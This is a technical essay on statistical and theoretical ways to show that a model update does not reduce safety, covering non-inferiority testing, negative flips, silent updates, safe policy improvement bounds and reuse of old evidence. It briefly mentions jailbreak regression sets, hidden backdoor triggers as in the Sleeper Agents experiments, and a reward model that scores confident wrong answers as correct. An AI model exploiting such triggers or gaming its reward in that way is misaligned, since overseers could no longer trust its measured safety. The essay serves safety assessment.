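The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 0.005 is the share of items that differ, and the 0.001 is the margin. The two versions should differ on about 155 of the 31,000 items, and the result depends on how those items split:

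| New version worse on | New version better on | Measured rise | p in the sign test | 95% upper bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 77 | 0.00 points | 0.50 | 0.07 points |
| 85 | 70 | 0.05 points | 0.13 | 0.11 points |
| 95 | 60 | 0.11 points | 0.003 | 0.18 points |

Only the 78-to-77 split passes the non-inferiority test. With the 85-to-70 split, the developer could truthfully report no significant decline, but a rise of more than 0.1 points would still be plausible.

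Halving the margin to 0.05 points quadruples the number of items needed, to about 124,000. The same happens if the margin stays at 0.1 points but the new version is really 0.05 points worse, because only half the margin is left for error. If the new version is really 0.1 points better, the test needs only about 7,700 items. Pairing reduces the number of items, but by less than it does for common failures. If both versions fail on 0.4% of requests, a comparison with separate samples would need about 49,000 items for each version.

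Testing several measures makes it harder for a good update to pass. If ten independent measures each have an 80% chance of passing an equally safe version, the chance that all ten pass it is only 11%. To raise the overall chance back to 80%, the developer needs a little over twice as many items for each measure. Kübler and colleagues describe ways to reach a single decision from several benchmarks. Pooling all the items into one test works best when a decline affects every benchmark, but it lets gains on one benchmark offset losses on another, which separate margins are meant to prevent. Their alternative, the max drop test, uses the benchmark with the clearest decline and corrects for that selection.

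The same team suggests saving effort by removing items on which the model's results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions and discarded those that it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept more than 85% of the items on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The shortcut is riskier for safety tests, because a newly trained version may fail on a request that its predecessor always handled safely, and a developer who has removed that request won't notice.

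Tests with tens of thousands of answers usually need automated scoring, and scoring errors can look like changes in the model. OpenAI investigated one hate-speech score in its GPT-5.5 comparison and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which did not violate its policies.

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but lowering it to zero does not remove the variation. Computers round the results of calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on what other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with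 large language models* (2026) cites Google's documentation that Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward ignore the temperature setting, so users of those models cannot choose it.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when its verdicts on individual problems change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

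Random flips go in both directions, so they make a paired test less precise but don't bias it. If the versions in the running example differed on 1.3% of items instead of 0.5%, the developer would need about 80,000 items. Running each item several times and comparing averages reduces the noise. It doesn't replace a varied test set, because running the same 3,100 items ten times doesn't test any other requests. Agents have more sources of variation. *AgentAssay* (2026) lists random sampling, delays in the tools an agent uses, and the contents of its context.

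In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how misleading single runs can be. He gave 2,000 exam questions ten times each to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and borrowed a method from clinical psychology to decide which changes exceeded the noise. A single run at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. It flagged 329 questions, 83 of which had not reliably changed. Part of the disagreement may arise because the repeated runs used a higher temperature.

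### Failures hidden by a better average

Two versions with the same failure rate can fail on different requests. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips, items that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. They trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both classifiers were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images. In another experiment, they trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, and the overall error rate hardly changed.

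Language models show the same pattern. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in various updates, and more of them when the average gain was small. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged document relevance better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had got right.

In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall. It reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. Physics was the only one of the four subjects in which more questions got worse than better. In a Qwen update with an average gain of 2.8 points, the only such subject was law. Some of these changes mean less than they seem to, because a model that nearly always answers a question correctly can get worse on it but has little room to improve. For Qwen, the number of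 questions that got worse was also no higher than randomly relabelling the versions could produce.

Developers would benefit from predicting which requests the new model will handle worse than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests several signals, such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' predictions, and finds that the best signal depends on the type of task and on the update. Its proof of concept shows that some signals can be used to send risky requests back to the old model, which is possible only while the old model is still running.

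Negative flips do not invalidate a chained argument about total risk, because the inequality for accumulated margins depends only on overall rates. They matter when the new failures are more serious than the ones they replace, or when people rely on the old version in the cases that have changed. A clinic that has checked a model's answers about drug doses is worse off if those answers become wrong, even if the model has improved elsewhere.

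Since even an unchanged model flips on some items, a developer cannot require zero negative flips on a large test. A strict rule is more practical for a short list of critical cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core tasks and past failures, which the developer reruns whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. OpenAI similarly checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, which testers had found in earlier periods. A frozen set covers only known problems, so *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set at each update. It also proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request:

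D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the action version t takes on request x, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a human. A high value of D gives the developer a list of requests to inspect, but does not mean the update is bad. D misses cases in which both versions answer and only the new answer is harmful.

Reporting results separately for each type of task can reveal regressions that a total would hide. In a small comparison of several Claude models on programming tasks, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions remained stable, while tasks that required structured data went wrong more often. The type of update may also matter. In a small pilot study of text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) flagged the most regressions after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and only one after quantization, which stores the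 model's numbers at lower precision.

### Testing the version that users get

A comparison supports the step claim only if users receive the version that the developer tested. A provider can change the system prompt, the safety filters or the numerical precision without changing the model's name, and such details can affect performance. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 18% on their benchmarks, compared with 57% for the original. The cause was apparently a bug in the software that ran the model, because the loss was much smaller with other software.

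Silent changes are hard for outsiders to distinguish from random variation. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause, but a single failure could equally be random variation.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, audited how well outsiders can connect published safety evaluations with the models that nine providers offer to developers. They call a change silent if it materially affects the system's behaviour and the provider does not disclose it. They found:

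| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Use versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Name the exact version that they evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic was the only provider that named the evaluated version, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its results are the maximum across several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so an auditor cannot tell which dated version produced the published results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

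The reference version can change too. OpenAI says that the scores for older models in its GPT-5.6 report come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. Retesting the old model is good practice because both versions then get the same test under the same conditions. But if the snapshot has changed since its full assessment, the new comparison is no longer with the version that the base case covers.

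The audit was limited to public documents and ordinary developer access, and only one person assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence. A provider may keep exact internal records of what it tested and released, in which case its staff can rely on the comparison even though outsiders cannot check it. Independent testing only partly solves this, because six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. The technical obstacle is smaller. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models and identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the model in use is identical to the one tested.

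## Proving in advance that an update is an improvement

A non-inferiority test compares two versions after training has produced both. Theorems from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, instead set conditions on the update itself. An update that meets these conditions cannot make the system worse by the chosen measure.

The theorems describe a system that passes through a series of states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return, η, is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less:

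η = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is often a single score for the finished answer.

### The penalty for moving away from the old policy

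Suppose a developer has data from an old policy and wants to know the return of a new one before running it. The useful quantity is the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy throughout. An exact identity links the two returns:

η(new) = η(old) + sum over states of (new policy's visits to the state) × (average advantage of its actions there)

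If the average advantage is at least zero in every state, the new policy cannot be worse. But the developer has only estimates of the advantages, so the new policy will probably choose badly in some states. The developer also doesn't know how often the new policy will visit each state. For example, a robot that learns to walk faster may reach a staircase that it never came near under the old policy.

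Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual update, which always picks the action with the highest estimated value, guarantees little. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee is only that the return will fall by no more than 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 1.98, which is larger than the full range of possible returns.

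One way to guarantee that an update improves a policy is to move only part of the way toward a better candidate. The new policy acts like the old one with probability 1 − α and like the candidate with probability α. If the candidate's average advantage over the old policy is A, the largest possible reward is R and the discount factor is γ, setting α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.99, A = 0.1 and R = 1, the new policy follows the candidate in an average of one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is about 0.1% of the largest possible reward.

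Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. The proof starts with an estimate, L, which replaces the new policy's visits in the identity with the old policy's visits, since the data record those. To see how wrong L can be, imagine running the two policies side by side so that they choose different actions at any step with a probability of at most α. L correctly counts the effect of their first disagreement, so an error arises only if they disagree at least twice. The probability of disagreeing at two given steps is about α², and a policy that looks 100 steps ahead has on the order of 100 × 100 pairs of steps. The error therefore grows with α² and with 1/(1 − γ)². The exact result is:

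η(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γ/(1 − γ)²] × ε × α²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and α is the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state. Total variation distance is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others.

If each update maximises the right-hand side, the return can never fall. Keeping the old policy makes the right-hand side equal to η(old), so the maximum is at least η(old), and the new return is at least that maximum. The returns therefore satisfy η₀ ≤ η₁ ≤ η₂ and so on. This chained argument has no margins to add up, and the claim for each step follows from how the developer chose the update.

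The guarantee is expensive because the penalty factor is so large. At γ = 0.99 it is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600. The estimated gain can be at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 200αε, so even in the best case the gain exceeds the penalty only if α is below 200/39,600, about 0.5%. The limit depends heavily on how far ahead the policy looks:

| Discount factor γ | Steps ahead, 1/(1 − γ) | Penalty factor | Largest change with any guaranteed gain |
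|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996,000 | 0.05% |

These are limits for an ideal update. If the estimated gain is a tenth of the maximum, the largest change is also a tenth of the figure in the table.

Schulman and colleagues write that the penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps", and their practical algorithm departs from the theory in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, applies this limit to the average change across states instead of the largest, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages. They set the limit at 0.01 in KL divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, which allows an average change of about 7% in total variation. The algorithm taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and its return usually rose from one update to the next,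 but the theory no longer guaranteed that it would.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that an update within a KL limit of δ can still reduce the return, but by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound allows any possible drop once ε is above about 0.07.

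### Bounds for language models

Developers train language models with descendants of trust region policy optimization, and recent papers such as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still start from the 2015 bound. However, discounting suits language models badly, because often nobody can tell whether an answer is correct until it is complete. Training therefore effectively uses a discount factor of γ = 1, which makes the bound's penalty factor infinite. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the guaranteed region then contains only the old policy. They add that limiting the size of updates can still stabilise training, but the developer has to tune the limit because the classical theory no longer gives a usable value.

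A proof can also cap the length of the answer instead of discounting. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) does this to prove monotonic improvement for models that learn from a teacher model. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate such bounds for an answer of 4,096 tokens with a score between 0 and 1. They assume a very small update, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound on the error of the estimated gain is then 1,677. By also measuring how much the distribution over whole answers changes, they reduce it to 4.1.

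Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long answers. At these settings, though, an update qualifies only if its estimated gain is above 4.1, and no actual gain can exceed 1. Halving both distances in the bound would lower this threshold to about 1, so a useful guarantee would require still smaller updates.

The bound also depends on the largest change at any token in any context the model could reach. A small average change is not enough, because a policy can change completely in a very rare context and barely affect the average. A prompt containing a hidden trigger, like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, is such a context. Li and colleagues propose excluding from training every sampled answer in which the change at any token exceeds the limit. If nearly all answers pass, that is evidence, but not proof, that the limit holds everywhere.

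A step claim doesn't require improvement, so a simpler bound is enough. Let D be the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers, averaged over prompts. The share of answers of any given kind can change by at most D, so a single measurement covers every definition of harm. In the example with 4,096 tokens, D is 0.05, so the share of harmful answers can increase by at most 5 percentage points. This guaranteed limit is fifty times the margin of 0.1 points in the running example. The distance can grow with every token, so guaranteeing that margin for answers of 1,000 tokens could require a change of no more than one part in a million at each token.

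### Adopting a policy only when the data support it

A developer who can't bound the effect of an update in advance can still use data from the old policy to decide whether to adopt the new one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose this procedure:

1. Choose a minimum return and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%.
2. Use a fifth of the recorded runs to search for one promising candidate.
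3. Use the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

Splitting the data matters because a search that tests many candidates on the same data will eventually find one that passes by luck. As in a non-inferiority test, too little data leads to rejection, but here the candidate never has to run. Importance sampling estimates its performance from the old policy's recorded runs, weighting each run by how many times as likely the new policy was to produce it as the old one.

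In a standard simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, the most cautious version of the method made no change with 50 runs but found a safe improvement with 900. Versions that make statistical assumptions that don't strictly hold needed fewer runs. The share of wrong adoptions stayed below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%, and was zero in a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's data. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration as a practical safety method, but on a grid of 16 squares it needed more runs than their plots covered to make a single change.

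In these experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the first policy's return and stayed fixed for all later updates. This prevented small losses from accumulating, but the chance of wrongly adopting a policy could still grow with each round. The original paper stated that the chance of at least one wrong adoption in k rounds was at most twice the error rate of a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to k times that rate, so with a 5% rate it reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

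Importance sampling works poorly for long sequences. If a new language model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 1,000-token answer, the weight of that answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few such answers can dominate the estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

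Their own method counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Elsewhere, the method can change the probabilities to improve the policy. Thomas's method accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas this one can improve a policy in familiar situations and leave it unchanged in rare ones.

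The guarantee applies to environments with a finite number of states, and its thresholds are very large. One test environment is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and γ = 0.95. If the developer accepts a loss of up to a tenth of the maximum return and a 5% chance of error, the underlying formula requires about 8 million observations of each move in each square. Laroche and colleagues instead treat the threshold as an adjustable setting. They also tested a variant that may reduce the probability of rarely seen actions but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, but it was safer than the guaranteed version in most of their experiments.

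Later work has reduced the amount of data needed, but it remains large. With the tighter bounds in *More for Less* (2023), improvement on a similar grid starts with about half as much data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that some successors of the method are not provably safe as published, and that the guarantees become helpful only with "huge amounts of data". *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the amount needed for each state and action as substantial. A language model's states are whole conversations, most of which occur only once, so a method that relied on exact counts would copy the old model almost everywhere.

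*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also falls back on the old policy case by case, but for single yes-or-no decisions rather than long sequences. The learner can abstain when it is unsure, and the old policy's decision is then used. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the rate of wrong adoptions stayed at or below 5%.

### A fixed limit in place of a predecessor

Achiam and colleagues separate safety from performance. In constrained policy optimization, the policy earns rewards and also incurs costs, such as damage to a factory or its workers. The developer sets a limit d on the total discounted cost. Each update tries to raise the return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit, and the resulting guarantee is:

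cost(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

The last term has the same form as the bound on the loss of return, with ε now measuring the cost advantage. At the usual settings it is again 1,400ε. But the bound starts from the limit d rather than from the previous policy's cost. If ε is 0.001 and each update meets its estimated constraint, the cost can exceed the limit by at most 1.4, whether after one update or a thousand. A bound relative to the previous policy's cost would allow another 1.4 at every update, or 14 after ten.

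A fixed limit also permits changes that a step claim would forbid. With a limit of 1%, an update could raise the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. The method therefore supports a claim that the model is safe enough, but not that it is as safe as before. Achiam and colleagues describe an ideal version of the update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit and never reduce the return. This guarantee still needs a base case, because it holds only if the first policy already meets the limit. The ideal version's steps are again too small to be practical, so Achiam and colleagues tested an approximation on simulated robots.

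*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies an absolute limit on risk to several kinds of system, including language models that answer questions. The developer starts from a reference policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely the new policy may make any answer. With this cap, data from the reference policy are enough to check whether the new policy stays within the risk limit. The cap also limits harm directly. If no answer can become more than 1.5 times as likely, a 0.4% rate of harmful answers can rise to at most 0.6%. Three such updates could raise the rate to 1.35%, unless each cap is measured against the original policy.

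### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most demanding form of step claim in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the proof must compare making the change now with continuing the current process, including the search for other proofs. A change that helps a little but prevents a better one later would fail this comparison.

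The design can handle an uncertain world, because the proof can be about expected results under a probabilistic model. But according to Wu and colleagues, such a model and proof are hard to obtain for changes to a complex learning system. For a chatbot, the model would have to describe how millions of people respond to its answers, and the proof would have to cover the effect of changing billions of parameters. A better theorem prover would help only with the proof, because someone would still have to describe the users accurately. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. There are also logical limits on what a system can prove about a successor that reasons the same way it does.

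### Improvement by whose measure

Each of these guarantees covers only its stated objective. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a reward of 1 for each helpful answer and −10 for each harmful one. The old version gives 80% helpful and 0.4% harmful answers, for an average reward of 0.76. The new version gives 90% helpful and 1.2% harmful answers, for an average of 0.78. The update raises the average reward, but it also triples the rate of harmful answers and takes it above the limit of 1%. A Gödel machine with this objective could prove that the update was useful and install it. A guarantee of safety needs an objective that measures only harm, or a separate limit on harm, as in constrained policy optimization.

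The guarantees also depend on the environment staying the same. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change, and that their guarantees are only approximate in such settings. A language model's users also change. In training, the environment includes whatever gives the rewards. If another model gives them and scores confident wrong answers as correct, the theorem guarantees a higher score from that model, even if the answers become less accurate.

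Most of the proofs assume either a small number of states or accurate estimates. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that when a system has to generalise between states, errors in its estimates can make the policy oscillate or get worse even with unlimited data, and that conservative policy iteration had no version that kept the guarantee at every step in this case. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, have since extended guarantees of this kind to neural networks that learn while acting. In their theory, the quality of the guarantee depends on how well the system predicts its environment. Their algorithm performed at least as well as standard ones on a set of Atari games.

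The theorems also describe a much smaller change than a new release. An update in the theory is a single adjustment during training, while a release may combine thousands of these with new data and new safeguards. The bounds still hold if the developer trains the new model from scratch, but the two models are then so different that they guarantee nothing useful. The bounds are most likely to help with small updates, such as a light round of fine-tuning, where a developer can measure how much the model has changed.

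## Deciding which earlier evidence still counts after an update

When a developer updates a model, most of the existing safety evidence is about the old version. Redoing all of it would remove the main advantage of a chained argument, but reusing all of it would assume that the update changed nothing important. To decide how much to keep, engineers can either give less weight to the old version's record of safe operation or trace which claims the update affects and redo the evidence for those.

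### Records from an older version

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when a long record of safe operation supports its safety. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this is too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the record of a slightly different version is still relevant, though it is hard to say how much less relevant it is.

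French rail law requires that a change to the railway leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to its previous level. Like substantial equivalence for medical devices, this principle lets an applicant argue by comparison with the existing system. But neither rule specifies how much that comparison should count once the applicant also has new test results. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it.

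### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

Bayesian statistics can give old evidence partial weight. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. With two versions, the prior has to cover every combination of the two failure rates, and few assessors could justify that much detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. The confidence horizons of Bishop and colleagues use the same principle.

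Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced...*, apply the method to a new system that the assessor believes is better than the old one. They express the belief that a new system is "no worse than the existing system" as a probability, c:

P(failure rate of the new system ≤ failure rate of the old system) = c

On its own, this belief supports very little. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's failure rate is p. With probability 1 − c the new system is worse, and nothing limits how much worse, so in the worst case it always fails. The expected failure rate can then be as high as:

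1 − c(1 − p)

In the running example, the first model answers 0.4% of requests harmfully. A developer who is 95% confident that the next model is no worse gets a worst-case rate of 5.4%, more than five times the 1% limit. A developer who is completely certain can still claim 0.4%.

Even a few tests of the new system help a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse:

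| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Further tests cannot bring the figure below 0.1%. The stated beliefs allow a prior in which neither system can have a failure rate below one in 1,000, and test results cannot give probability to values that the prior excludes. To claim a lower figure, the assessor needs reason to think that the old system may be much better than the stated bound. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests bring the worst case down to 0.0037%, but hardly anyone could be that confident about a language model.

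Worst-case reasoning can also require more testing than ignoring the old system. In an example with a more detailed description of the old system and 90% confidence that the new one is no worse, 100,000 failure-free tests support an expected failure rate of about 1.1 in 10,000. A standard calculation that uses no earlier evidence needs about 40,000 failure-free tests to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first is an average and the second is a confidence bound, but the old record clearly doesn't save much testing here.

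### A prior that only looks cautious

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic once test results come in, even though it gives no credit for any improvement.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 100,000, and both are equally likely. The new system then passes 1,000 tests. A system that fails once in 100 would almost never pass them all, so an assessor who reuses the old distribution concludes that the new system fails about once in 100,000. But the update may have turned a bad system into a mediocre one that fails once in 1,000. A mediocre system passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the results do not rule it out. An assessor who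 allows for this possibility gets an expected failure rate of about 1 in 3,600, some 27 times higher than the first estimate.

The gap is smaller with the smooth distributions in the paper. In one case, the old system's average failure rate is about 0.1%. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure rate of 0.008%, while the worst case is 0.014%. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is almost three times the rate expected from the old distribution. An AI developer could make the same mistake after a safety fix that makes a jailbreak work less often without stopping it.

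### How many new tests an old record replaces

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They aim to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

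Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% with 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight for one. The benefit then levels off, because more winter driving does not show whether the winter results apply to summer.

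The reported confidence levels seem slightly too high. If the summer failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with a probability of 80%, and just over 1 in 1,000 with a probability of 20%, all the stated beliefs hold, but the first confidence level is 82.7%, which is lower than the reported worst case of 84.4%.

The example changes the driving conditions and keeps the software the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same for a new system in old conditions and an old system in new ones. In both cases, the hard part is justifying the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding. Weather and traffic statistics give some basis for comparing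 two seasons, but developers have no comparable statistics for how retraining changes a language model.

Surprisingly, a longer record can eventually reduce worst-case confidence. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The company wants to show that the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles in the second city, about the average for human drivers. For each city, it is 90% confident that the car meets a goal a hundred times stricter, and it is 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. Their formula gives these results before the car has driven in the second city:

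| Miles without a death in the first city | Worst-case confidence for the second city |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 92.0% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 7.55 billion | 88.9% |
| 100 billion | 0.08% |

A hundred billion miles without a death would suggest that the car is even safer in the first city than the strict goal requires. But the company's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that, if the car is that safe in the first city, it is slightly too dangerous in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this absurd. They advise assessors to look for further evidence that would rule it out, and warn them against simply choosing whichever beliefs produce the best result.

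Which earlier evidence still counts depends on the kind of change. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop a dangerous action, then, apart from rare design errors in the monitor, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed, however reliable the old one was. A filter that can only block a chatbot's answers supports a similar claim about harmful answers. A bug fix supports a weaker claim because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and retraining is more like a bug fix than an added monitor.

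### Tracing what a change affects

Incremental certification means approving a changed system by assessing the change and keeping earlier evidence for the rest. It starts with change-impact analysis, in which engineers identify every claim in the safety case that the change might affect.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes automating part of this work. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the documents and components used to produce it, including their version numbers. When a document or component changes, software can find all the evidence that relied on the old version.

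Jaradat and Graydon give the example of a system that monitors the fuel level in heavy road vehicles whose engines also power the steering and brakes. Engineers simplify the software by moving the fuel calculation into the part that gives low-fuel warnings. The safety case contains an analysis showing that the software cannot get stuck. This analysis lists version 1.0 of the design, but the current version is 1.1, so the tool would flag the analysis as out of date. With further records, the tool could follow longer chains, for instance from a component's endurance test to a failure analysis that uses the result, and then to a calculation that uses the failure analysis. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built the tool or tested whether it was worthwhile.

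Later work makes the tracing more exact. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal method and a tool that show which parts of a safety case need revision after a change. The method covers whole families of related products, and the paper applies it to a family of medical devices. One example is the claim that a device always reaches a safe state after an alarm. The evidence for this claim includes a computer check of the design and an expert's judgement that the formula used in the check expresses the requirement correctly. If engineers change the design without changing the requirement, they have to repeat the check, but the expert's judgement still holds.

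All of this works only for dependencies that someone has recorded, and a new interaction between two parts of a system may not be among them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification by amendment missed such interactions in the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves modified aircraft under its Changed Product Rule. The US Department of Transportation attributed an earlier revision of the rule to a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved ones. The revision was meant to apply the latest safety standards to significant changes as far as practicable.

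Under the rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed areas of an aircraft, and any areas the change affects, comply with the regulations. Unaffected areas need no reassessment. The manufacturer can also meet an older version of a requirement if the change is not significant, the area is unaffected, or the latest version would add little safety or be impractical.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval in 2012, and in March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX by amending the previous generation's certificate. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the MAX had to meet some requirements dating from 1967 and others from the years up to Boeing's application. Boeing also chose to meet some later ones.

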